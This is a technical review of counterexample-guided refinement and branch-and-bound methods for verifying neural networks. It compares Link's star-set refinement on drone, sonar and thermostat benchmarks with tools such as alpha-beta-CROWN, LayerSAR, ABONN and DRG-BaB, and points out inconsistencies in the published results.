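The following times, in seconds, are for leaf-by-leaf refinement and tracing with cores. In the last column, the verifier also searches each new leaf for old counterexamples before running the full safety check.

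| Network | No heuristic | Remembered sources | Past origins exact | Past origins exact, old counterexamples first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AC1 | 14.1 | 14.6 | 12.0 | 12.8 |
| AC2 | 9.0 | 9.1 | 7.9 | 8.0 |
| AC3 | 86.5 | 87.9 | 87.4 | 92.5 |
| AC4 | 2,643 | 3,095 | 1,556 | 1,538 |
| AC5 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 3.6 | 3.4 |
| AC6 | 7.6 | 7.4 | 7.5 | 7.4 |
| AC7 | 603 | 685 | 314 | 377 |
| AC8 | 534 | 668 | 287 | 283 |

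Keeping past origins exact reduced the time by 41 to 48 percent on AC4, AC7 and AC8, the three slowest networks. It also allowed tracing with remembered origins to finish on AC4, in 3,125 seconds. AC3, AC5 and AC6 need only one refinement, so the heuristic cannot help there.

On AC7, the heuristic increased the final tree from 4 leaves to 14 and the number of leaves checked from 14 to 19, but the verifier took about half the time. The counts imply at most five false alarms, compared with nine or ten without the heuristic. Tracing attempts fell from 48 to 26, and the verifier rebuilt the tree less often. The solver also had smaller problems, because an exact step adds no coefficients to a star.

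On AC1, AC2 and AC4, the number of leaves checked and the number of leaves in the final tree were the same as in the two-neuron example from the previous section, both with and without this heuristic.

Remembered sources changed the run only on AC7, where they reduced tracing attempts from 48 to 44. On the other networks, comparing new stars with the stored points had no effect on the refinements, and it made the verifier 17 percent slower on AC4 and 25 percent slower on AC8. A single stored point was too narrow a test to be useful on this benchmark.

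When the verifier looked for old counterexamples first, its running time changed by less than 7 percent on seven networks. On AC7 it was 20 percent slower, because the number of leaves checked rose from 19 to 30. An old counterexample replaces one the solver would have chosen, so its trace can lead to a less useful origin. Link describes this single result as inconclusive.

### Refinement against exact and approximate analysis

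Link's main comparison used the combination he judged best: leaf-by-leaf refinement, tracing with cores, past origins exact, and plain safety checks. The exact analysis searches depth first. Times are in seconds.

| Network | Verdict | Approximate | Exact | Refinement | Leaves checked, exact | Leaves checked + tracing attempts, refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AC1 | safe | 2.4 | 13.1 | 12.0 | 25 | 6 + 11 |
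| AC2 | safe | 2.4 | 3.6 | 7.9 | 5 | 6 + 9 |
| AC3 | safe | 24.3 | 159 | 87.4 | 81 | 3 + 8 |
| AC4 | safe | 105 | timeout | 1,556 | – | 6 + 13 |
| AC7 | safe | 43.2 | 140 | 314 | 88 | 19 + 26 |
| AC5 | unsafe | 1.7 | 1.5 | 3.6 | 3 | 2 + 9 |
| AC6 | unsafe | 3.5 | 5.3 | 7.5 | 4 | 2 + 10 |
| AC8 | unsafe | 77.2 | 94.2 | 287 | 3 | 5 + 32 |

The approximate analysis was inconclusive in all eight cases, including the five safe ones. Refinement always begins with the same approximate path, so it can't be faster than the approximate analysis. It can be faster than the exact analysis only if all its tracing and rebuilding takes less time than the difference between the exact and approximate running times.

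On the unsafe networks, exact depth-first search took little or no more time than the approximate path alone. It found a violation in AC5 before the approximate path would have been complete. On AC8, it took only 17 seconds longer than the approximate path, while refinement took three times as long as exact search.

The order of the exact search also affects its running time. Breadth-first search took 361 seconds on AC8, and refinement would have looked faster compared with that version. On the safe networks, the two search orders took about the same time.

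Refinement did best on AC3 and AC4. On AC3, a single exact step was enough and gave a tree with two leaves instead of 81, nearly halving the time. On AC4, four leaves were enough to prove safety, while the exact analysis ran out of time. The gain on AC1 was only 8 percent. Refinement saved nothing on AC2, where it checked six leaves and the exact tree has only five.

AC7 is harder to explain, because refinement made only 45 checks and tracing attempts in total but took more than twice as long as the exact analysis, which checked 88 leaves. Link attributes the slower time to the size of the solver's problems. Every star in the exact tree had 12 coefficients and at most 32 inequalities, while the stars in refinement had up to 20 coefficients and 48 inequalities.

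An approximate path through AC7 took 43 seconds, as long as the exact analysis took for 27 leaves on average. On AC1 at radius 0.1, one approximate path took as long as more than 500 exact leaves, so an approximate leaf would have to replace more than 500 exact ones to save time. About seven of these approximate paths fit in an hour, which helps to explain why refinement timed out although the exact analysis finished.

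This long running time may be specific to exact arithmetic. In the 2019 experiments by Tran and colleagues, the approximate star analysis took only seconds even where the exact one was slow. Those experiments used different networks and input sets, so the comparison is only suggestive.

The published tables contain two inconsistencies. When Link compares refinement with exact analysis, he gives depth-first search times but apparently breadth-first leaf counts for AC6 and AC8 (1 and 13). The backup slides of his presentation swap the headings for the two radii.

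### Sonar signals

The second benchmark uses 208 sonar signals, bounced off rocks or metal cylinders, that Terry Sejnowski and R. Gorman published in 1988. The network has 60 inputs, a hidden layer of 60 ReLU neurons, one neuron with a hard sigmoid and one with a unit step, which outputs 0 for rock and 1 for metal. The verifier must show that the network correctly classifies every input in a box of radius 0.0001 around a signal.

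For 198 of the signals, the exact and approximate analyses performed the same computation. Presumably the box is so small that no neuron needed a split. Link compared times, in seconds, for the other ten:

| Signal | Verdict | Approximate | Refinement | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | unsafe | 7.6 | 8.0 | 6.6 |
| 27 | safe | 10.2 | 10.9 | 11.0 |
| 48 | unsafe | 7.2 | 1,039 | 6.8 |
| 70 | safe | 10.8 | 11.4 | 10.5 |
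| 88 | safe | 14.3 | 15.1 | 14.1 |
| 94 | safe | 13.4 | 14.2 | 12.6 |
| 97 | safe | 8.5 | 9.0 | 8.3 |
| 98 | safe | 15.4 | 15.8 | 16.8 |
| 167 | safe | 8.0 | 8.6 | 7.4 |
| 176 | safe | 8.9 | 9.5 | 8.8 |

The approximate analysis proved all eight safe cases, so refinement never had to trace anything, and its bookkeeping added only 3 to 7 percent overhead. Exact analysis was still faster than refinement in six of these cases because there was so little to split.

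Signals 9 and 48 each needed four tracing attempts to reach a counter input, but signal 48 took 130 times as long. The only difference Link reports is that the path for signal 48 had one approximate step, at the hard sigmoid. He calls the slowdown unexplained, though he names signal 27 in the text, which doesn't fit the times. Long fractions are a plausible cause, because the number of attempts was the same. The forward run suggested earlier might have found this violation without any tracing.

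### A thermostat

The third benchmark is a network from Jiang's thesis *Verifying AI-Controlled Hybrid Systems* (2023). It takes a room's temperature and the state of its heater as input, and outputs whether the heater should be on. The network has two hidden layers of ten ReLU neurons and a unit step at the output. One of the two input sets contains all temperatures up to 17 with no lower limit, so analyzing it requires the rules of Antal and colleagues for unbounded sets.

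The benchmark requires the heater to switch off between 22 and 23 degrees and to switch on at 17 or below. Link also tested the opposite requirements to get more data. Times are in milliseconds.

| Temperature | Heater before | Required after | Approximate | Refinement | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 to 23 | on | off | 199 | 193 | 291 |
| 22 to 23 | on | on | 192 | 451 | 291 |
| up to 17 | off | off | 262 | 256 | 444 |
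| up to 17 | off | on | 267 | 235 | 474 |

According to Link, the network satisfies only the requirement in the last row. It therefore fails one of the two properties that the benchmark was designed to check, which he doesn't discuss. Refinement was faster than exact analysis in three of the four cases, and slower in the one that needed many traces and checks.

These times are also imprecise. In the last row, refinement did at least as much work as the approximate analysis but appears 12 percent faster, so small differences between times under a second mean little. Link gives only one time for each case, so the variation between runs is unknown for the longer times too.

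### Missing comparisons

Link compared his method only with exact and approximate analyses in his own program, and did not run nnenum, NNV, Marabou or α,β-CROWN on these benchmarks. He also did not test a version of the loop that skips tracing and always refines the first approximate step, as he describes nnenum doing. With the same stars, solver and machine, that version would have shown whether tracing finds good enough origins to justify the time it takes.

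The yearly verification competition makes tools easier to compare by standardising the file formats for networks and specifications and the hardware on which the tools run (Kaulen et al., 2025, *VNN-COMP 2025 Report*). The times on Link's desktop computer can't be compared directly with competition results.

Two features of the experiments probably favour refinement. Link chose the best combination of heuristics on the same eight drone cases he then used to compare refinement with exact analysis. The exact analysis, which is easy to run in parallel, used only one of the machine's eight cores. He notes that refinement is harder to run in parallel because it keeps deleting and rebuilding parts of the tree that other processes may be working on.

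The solver's exact arithmetic may have the opposite effect, since long fractions seem to slow approximate steps and traces more than exact steps. Using rounded numbers could change their relative speeds, but tracing would then have to account for rounding errors.

Link proposes two ways to reduce the number of refinements. The verifier could choose counterexamples by their distance from the safe outputs, which might lead to origins that matter more. It could also trace a symbolic description of many points at once to find the earliest origin, or all of them, in a single pass. That would address the weakness of tracing a single point but make each solver call more complex.

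## Counterexamples as guides in branch and bound, 2022–2026

Like Link's loops, branch-and-bound verifiers start from a rough over-approximation and add precision where a proof fails, but most choose the next neuron to split without using a counterexample. The leading example, α,β-CROWN, relaxes activations much as an approximate star step does, but it needs no linear programs and handles thousands of cases at once on a graphics processor (GPU).

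### One linear bound for each case

Branch and bound divides a verification problem into cases. A case consists of the input set and a fixed sign for each neuron that the verifier has split on so far. For each case, the verifier computes a lower bound on the margin, a quantity that is positive when the output is safe. As Li, Song and Li (2026), in *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*, describe their version, it works through a list that at first contains one case without any signs:

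1. Take a case from the list and compute its bound. If the bound is positive, the case is safe and needs no further work.
2. Otherwise, run the real network on an input that the relaxation considers unsafe. If the output really is unsafe, report a counter input.
3. If not, choose an unstable neuron and put two new cases on the list, one for each sign of its input.

When the list is empty, the network is safe.

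For the bound, α,β-CROWN encloses an unstable neuron between two lines. One is the upper side of the triangle. The other is a ≥ α·y, with a slope α between 0 and 1 that the verifier can adjust. The verifier starts from the margin and replaces each neuron's output with the line that keeps the bound valid, layer by layer, until only the inputs remain:

margin ≥ w·x + b.

Minimizing such an expression over a box of inputs doesn't require a solver. The minimum occurs when each input with a positive weight in w is at its lower limit and each input with a negative weight is at its upper limit.

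In the example network with the specification o ≤ 2.5, the margin is 2.5 − a1 − a2. Both a1 and a2 have a minus sign, so their upper bounds apply, and the margin is at least 2.5 − (y1/2 + 1) − (y2/2 + 1) = 0.5 − x1. The minimum is −0.5 at x1 = 1, which is the same false alarm as before, with o = 3.

Fixing a neuron's sign makes its ReLU exact, but the minimum is still taken over the whole box, including inputs where the neuron has the other sign. *From Counterexamples to Confidence* (Afzal, 2026) explains that the β in the tool's name stands for multipliers that correct this. For example, when y1 ≥ 0 and y2 ≥ 0, the output is o = 2·x1. Its true minimum in this case is 0, but minimizing the formula over the box gives −2. Subtracting β1·y1 + β2·y2 with non-negative multipliers never raises the value inside the case, so the minimum over the box is still a valid lower bound. With β1 = β2 = 1,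 the formula becomes 2·x1 − (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2) = 0, which gives the exact minimum. A star gets the same information from the cuts in its predicate, but this requires solving a linear program.

### Nodes, splits and the order of work

Both methods grow a tree on demand, but their nodes hold different things.

| | Star tree, leaf-by-leaf refinement | Branch and bound in α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
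| A node holds | the star after the first few operations | the signs fixed so far, and bounds for the whole network |
| Nodes checked against the specification | final leaves | all |
| Order of splits along a path | the order of the network's operations | any |
| After a false alarm | delete everything below the origin, then rebuild | keep all earlier splits and add one |
| Work in progress | one path | many cases in parallel |

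A star tree saves work near the root because all the branches below a node share its star. Branch and bound has to propagate bounds through the network again after every split, but it can split a late neuron before an early one without losing the first split. Link's loops lose that split, which is why tracing can finish up to 3^n leaves. If branch and bound splits each neuron at most once on a path, it computes at most 2^(n+1) − 1 bounds, the same limit as for nnenum.

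In *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification*, Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe verifiers as usually visiting cases breadth first. This order suits a GPU, which needs many cases at a time, but it can take longer than depth-first search to find a violation.

### Strength depends on the hardware

Afzal ran his own tool and four leading verifiers on 8,496 problems. The branch-and-bound verifiers α,β-CROWN and Oval solved around 1,000 more than his tool, which solved about 150 more than Marabou and 619 more than the star-set tool nnenum.

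In *Using Counterexamples to Improve Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2023), Afzal, Gupta and Akshay found that Marabou did better than α,β-CROWN, the reverse of the result in the 2022 verification competition. They suggest that the results differed because the benchmarks were different and because, in the competition, α,β-CROWN ran on a GPU and Marabou on a CPU.

The GPU probably matters a great deal. Fukuda and colleagues tested α,β-CROWN on an eight-core machine for which they list no GPU. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem, it solved 110 of 336 problems on three networks for CIFAR-10 photographs. Li and colleagues used a fast GPU and networks with the same three names, and α,β-CROWN finished at least 95 percent of their problems with every splitting rule in their main comparison. Hardware explains only part of this gap, because the two groups chose different problems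 and Fukuda and colleagues left out easy ones.

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2022) report in *Efficient Complete Verification of Neural Networks via Layer-wised Splitting and Refinement* that in the 2021 competition, nnenum was the fastest complete verifier on the ACAS Xu networks, which have only five inputs.

### Keeping only the inputs that could fail

LayerSAR, a tool by Yin and colleagues, uses a failed proof to shrink the input set. It derives bounds that are linear in the inputs. If a bound allows a violation, a solver finds an input at which it does, and the tool runs the network on that input. If the output is safe, the tool adds a constraint that keeps only the inputs at which the bound still allows a violation, since the bound proves the others safe. It then splits on a neuron and computes the smallest box around the remaining inputs in each half, which makes the triangles smaller.

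In the example, the bound is o ≤ x1 + 2, so only inputs with x1 > 0.5 could violate o ≤ 2.5. On that part of the square, y1 and y2 range over [−0.5, 2] instead of [−2, 2], and the upper sides of the triangles become a ≤ 0.8·y + 0.4. Their sum gives

o ≤ 1.6·x1 + 0.8 ≤ 2.4,

which proves the specification without a single split. LayerSAR as published splits before it shrinks the box, so it would analyse the example three times where two are enough.

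LayerSAR chooses which neuron to split without using the spurious counterexample. It picks the neuron with the widest interval in the first layer that still has unstable neurons. Every ReLU before that layer is already stable, so the neuron's input is an exact linear function of the network's inputs. Each split therefore makes at least one more neuron stable, and the tree's depth can't exceed the number of neurons that were unstable after the first analysis.

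LayerSAR solved all 180 ACAS Xu cases in a total of 188 seconds, nnenum in 400 and the verifier Venus2 in 527. Most of LayerSAR's speed comes from shrinking the box. When Yin and colleagues let it shrink the range of only the first input, the total rose to 436,330 seconds, about five days. The choice of layer also mattered. On the first of the four properties, which every splitting strategy proved for all 45 networks, LayerSAR took 108 seconds, compared with 1,642 for gradient-based neuron selection and 25,971 for random selection. Within the chosen layer, the choice of neuron made little difference. Taking the narrowest neuron instead of the widest raised the total for all 180 cases from 188 to 261 seconds.

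Shrinking the box takes two linear programs per input variable, so an ACAS Xu network needs 10 and a 784-pixel image of a digit needs 1,568. Yin and colleagues report that LayerSAR's bounds on such images were looser than those of nnenum and Venus2, so it missed some proofs of safety at medium-sized disturbances. At larger disturbances, where most cases are unsafe, it found more violations than either tool.

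### Comparing a relaxed run with a real one

Afzal, Gupta and Akshay use the counterexample to choose which neurons to refine. Their method starts with DeepPoly's relaxation, and a solver looks for a run of the relaxed network that ends in an unsafe output. This run gives every neuron a value. The verifier then runs the real network on the same input. If the real output is safe, some of the relaxed values must have caused the unsafe result.

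To find the neurons to refine, the verifier starts at the first ReLU layer and replaces as many relaxed values as it can with the true ones, while ensuring that the relaxation can still reach the same unsafe output. This is a MaxSAT problem, in which some constraints must hold and a solver satisfies as many of the others as possible. If every value in the layer can be replaced, the verifier keeps the true values and moves to the next ReLU layer. Otherwise it marks the neurons whose values could not be replaced, removes their abstraction and repeats the analysis. Afzal later added a search that starts near the output, which is faster when the fault lies in a deep layer.

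In the example's first false alarm, the input is (1, 0), the relaxed values are (1.5, 1.5) and the true values are (1, 1). Replacing either relaxed value with its true value lowers the output to 2.5, so the method marks both neurons, while tracing selects only neuron 2. If the solver returns the input (1, 1) with relaxed values (2, 1), the true values are (2, 0), and the method marks only neuron 2. The main difference is that this method keeps the input fixed, while tracing may select a source that belongs to a different input.

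Afzal points out that choosing neurons by weights or gradients does not guarantee progress, whereas refining the marked neurons always removes the counterexample. In his comparison, the tool solved 121 problems that none of the four other verifiers could solve. Since α,β-CROWN solved far more overall, the method looks more useful as a complement to it than as a replacement.

### Visiting the most suspicious case first

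Fukuda and colleagues leave the choice of neuron to an existing rule and change the order of the cases. Their tool, ABONN, estimates how likely a case is to contain a real violation:

λ · depth / K + (1 − λ) · p / p_min.

Here p is the bound on the case's margin, p_min is the lowest such bound, K is the number of neurons in the network, and λ is a weight, set to 0.5. A violation is more likely when the bound is very negative. It is also more likely at greater depth, because after many splits little over-approximation remains that could have caused a false alarm. A case that the verifier has proved safe gets −∞, and one with a real counterexample gets +∞.

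ABONN searches down the tree from the root. At each node it chooses the child with the higher total of its estimate and a bonus, which is larger for a child explored less. In the paper's example, the root has the bound −2.7 and its children have −2.52 and −2.65. ABONN expands the child with −2.65 first and finds a real violation below it, so it visits two fewer cases than a breadth-first search would.

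The depth term is tiny in large networks. One of the CIFAR-10 networks has 4,852 neurons, so with λ = 0.5, 20 splits add only 0.002 to the estimate. Fukuda and colleagues found that this value of λ worked best, but it also halves the other term relative to the bonus for less explored branches. The improvement may come from that change rather than from depth.

They tested ABONN on 552 problems, with the following numbers solved:

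| Networks | Problems | Breadth first | α,β-CROWN | ABONN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, two networks | 216 | 154 | 139 | 149 |
| CIFAR-10, three networks | 336 | 76 | 110 | 248 |

The breadth-first version is the fairer comparison because it uses the same relaxation and the same rule for choosing neurons as ABONN. On one of the MNIST networks, ABONN's search order helped on unsafe problems and made almost no difference on safe ones. Bak and colleagues saw a similar pattern with depth-first search.

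On a CIFAR-10 network, however, ABONN was also faster on safe problems. Fukuda and colleagues suspect that the order in which it visits cases led to better choices of which neuron to split. But in their pseudocode, that choice depends only on the signs already fixed in a case, so a safe problem should produce the same tree in any order. The program may differ from the pseudocode, or the speedup may have another cause.

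Zhang, Fukuda and colleagues apply the same estimate to 690 problems in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*. One version of their method always takes the most suspicious case. Another accepts less promising cases early on and becomes stricter over time, as in simulated annealing. They report speedups of up to 25 times on MNIST and 80 times on CIFAR-10, and the method again did particularly well on unsafe problems. *Efficient incremental verification of neural networks* applies the idea to incremental verification, using 1,445 problems from 15 networks.

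### A counterexample from the bound itself

Ordering the cases helps little on a safe network, where the number of cases depends on which neurons the verifier splits. A counterexample could guide the choice of neurons, but the survey *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) notes that approximate analyses usually produce none when a check fails.

In a March 2026 preprint, Li and colleagues present DRG-BaB, a method that runs inside α,β-CROWN and finds a candidate counterexample with almost no computation. It takes the input at which the linear bound w·x + b is lowest, which they call the witness. A linear program over the full relaxation would find a more exact worst point, but it would run on the CPU and keep the GPU waiting. An adversarial attack is fast, but when it fails, it returns a point that satisfies the specification and so gives no information about the relaxation.

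If the real network's output at the witness is safe, the verifier gives every unstable neuron a score:

|A| · (height of the triangle's upper side at z − ReLU(z)) if A < 0, and 0 otherwise.

A is the neuron's coefficient in the bound on the margin, and z is its input at the witness. The first factor measures how strongly the neuron affects the bound. The second is the relaxation gap, the amount by which the upper side overestimates the neuron's output at z. If A is positive, the bound uses the lower line instead. The verifier can improve that line by adjusting its slope, but l and u fix the upper side, so Li and colleagues reserve splits for neurons where the bound uses the upper side.

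On the example network with o ≤ 2.5, the method runs as follows:

| Case | Margin is at least | Minimum | Witness | Gaps of neurons 1 and 2 | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No signs fixed | 0.5 − x1 | −0.5 | (1, −1) | 1 and 0 | split on y1 |
| y1 ≤ 0 | 1.5 − 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 | 0.5 | – | – | safe |
| y1 ≥ 0 | 1.5 − 1.5·x1 − 0.5·x2 | −0.5 | (1, 1) | 0 and 1 | split on y2 |
| y1 ≥ 0, y2 ≥ 0 | 2.5 − 2·x1 | 0.5 | – | – | safe |
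| y1 ≥ 0, y2 ≤ 0 | 2.5 − x1 − x2 | 0.5 | – | – | safe |

Five bounds are enough for this example, and none needs a solver. Leaf-by-leaf refinement with tracing finished six leaves and traced three counterexamples. But always splitting the first unstable neuron also takes five attempts, so the example is too small to show what the witness contributes.

The witness formula covers the whole input box and ignores the signs from earlier splits, so the witness for a deeper case can lie outside that case. The verdict is still sound because a violation anywhere in the box is real, but the scores may then point to the wrong neuron.

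Li and colleagues write that CEGAR has traditionally been used to build smaller versions of a network, for example by merging neurons, and they include the 2025 paper by Antal, Link and Ábrahám in that group. But the method in that paper keeps the whole network and refines single activations, so it is closer to DRG-BaB than their description suggests.

### Wide neurons and loose neurons

Li and colleagues motivate the score by comparing two neurons with equal weights. Neuron A has the interval [−2, 18] and an input of 8 at the witness. Neuron B has the interval [−4, 4] and an input of 0 at the witness.

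| Neuron | Width | Upper side | Height at the witness | True value | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 0.9·y + 1.8 | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| B | 8 | 0.5·y + 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

A rule that selects the widest interval would split A, although B's error is twice as large. A rule that selects the largest triangle would also split A, because the triangle's area is 18 for A and 8 for B.

But the example doesn't show that the verifier needs a counterexample, because a rule that compared only the maximum gaps would choose B without one. The gap is always largest at y = 0, where it is 1.8 for A and 2 for B. The example also gives both neurons the weight +1. If that is their coefficient in the margin, the published score is 0 for both, so the example's numbers fit that score only if the outputs are subtracted from the margin.

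### Results on image classifiers

Li and colleagues compare their score with two existing rules. BaBSR uses the current bounds to estimate how much a split would help. FSB tries some candidate splits before choosing one, which takes longer per split. The table gives the mean number of branches, with the median in brackets, and the mean time in seconds.

| Network | BaBSR | DRG-BaB | FSB | Time, BaBSR | Time, DRG-BaB | Time, FSB |
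|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 Deep | 1,699 (1) | 8 (0) | 6 (0) | 9.80 | 7.07 | 10.27 |
| CIFAR-10 Wide | 33,533 (5) | 52,884 (4) | 19,768 (3) | 25.18 | 30.90 | 19.61 |
| CIFAR-10 Base | 63,474 (52) | 48,757 (50) | 34,936 (32) | 40.66 | 29.37 | 26.11 |
| MNIST ConvBig | 911 (0) | 996 (0) | 651 (0) | 8.53 | 9.64 | 8.40 |

A few hard problems account for nearly all of the drop from 1,699 branches to 8 on the Deep network, where BaBSR's median is only 1 and the mean time falls by just 28 percent. On the Wide network, a few problems raise the mean time by more than half, although DRG-BaB is at least as fast as BaBSR on 93 percent of them. The score seems to help slightly on most problems and fail badly on some. FSB, which tests a few splits in advance, usually did better, with the fewest branches on all four networks and the lowest mean time on three.

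### How much the witness adds

Li and colleagues also replaced parts of the score one at a time. The table again gives mean branches and mean seconds.

| Version | Deep, branches | Deep, time | Wide, branches | Wide, time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full score | 8 | 7.1 | 52,884 | 30.9 |
| Gap at the centre of the domain | 11 | 7.5 | 79,847 | 45.1 |
| Intercept instead of the gap at the witness | 11,385 | 14.9 | 96,097 | 55.2 |
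| Gradients of the real network instead of A | 310,939 | 212.1 | 695,209 | 398.0 |

Using the witness in the score instead of the centre of the domain, a point unrelated to the failed proof, saves three branches and 0.4 seconds on the Deep network, and about a third of the branches and time on the Wide network. But BaBSR, an older rule that uses no witness, needed still fewer branches on the Wide network, 33,533.

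The coefficient A matters far more. Gradients of the real network vanish wherever a neuron is inactive, even if that neuron's relaxation is loose. They also describe the real network, although the error comes from the relaxed one. Demarchi and Guidotti's relevance ranking had a similar weakness.

Ignoring the lower side of the relaxation also had a large effect. Li and colleagues compared their score with one that counts gaps on both sides. On problems that both versions solved, the one-sided score reduced the mean number of branches from 976 to 9 on the Deep network, from 1,334 to 227 on Wide and from 43,855 to 578 on Base. This gain comes from knowing which errors α,β-CROWN can repair without a split, so it might not occur in a tool that uses a fixed lower line or the full triangle.

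The totals row in their problem-by-problem count for this comparison is wrong. It lists 63 problems on which the one-sided score needed fewer branches, 133 ties and no losses, which are the sums for Wide and Deep alone. With Base included, the totals are 124 wins, 167 ties and one loss.
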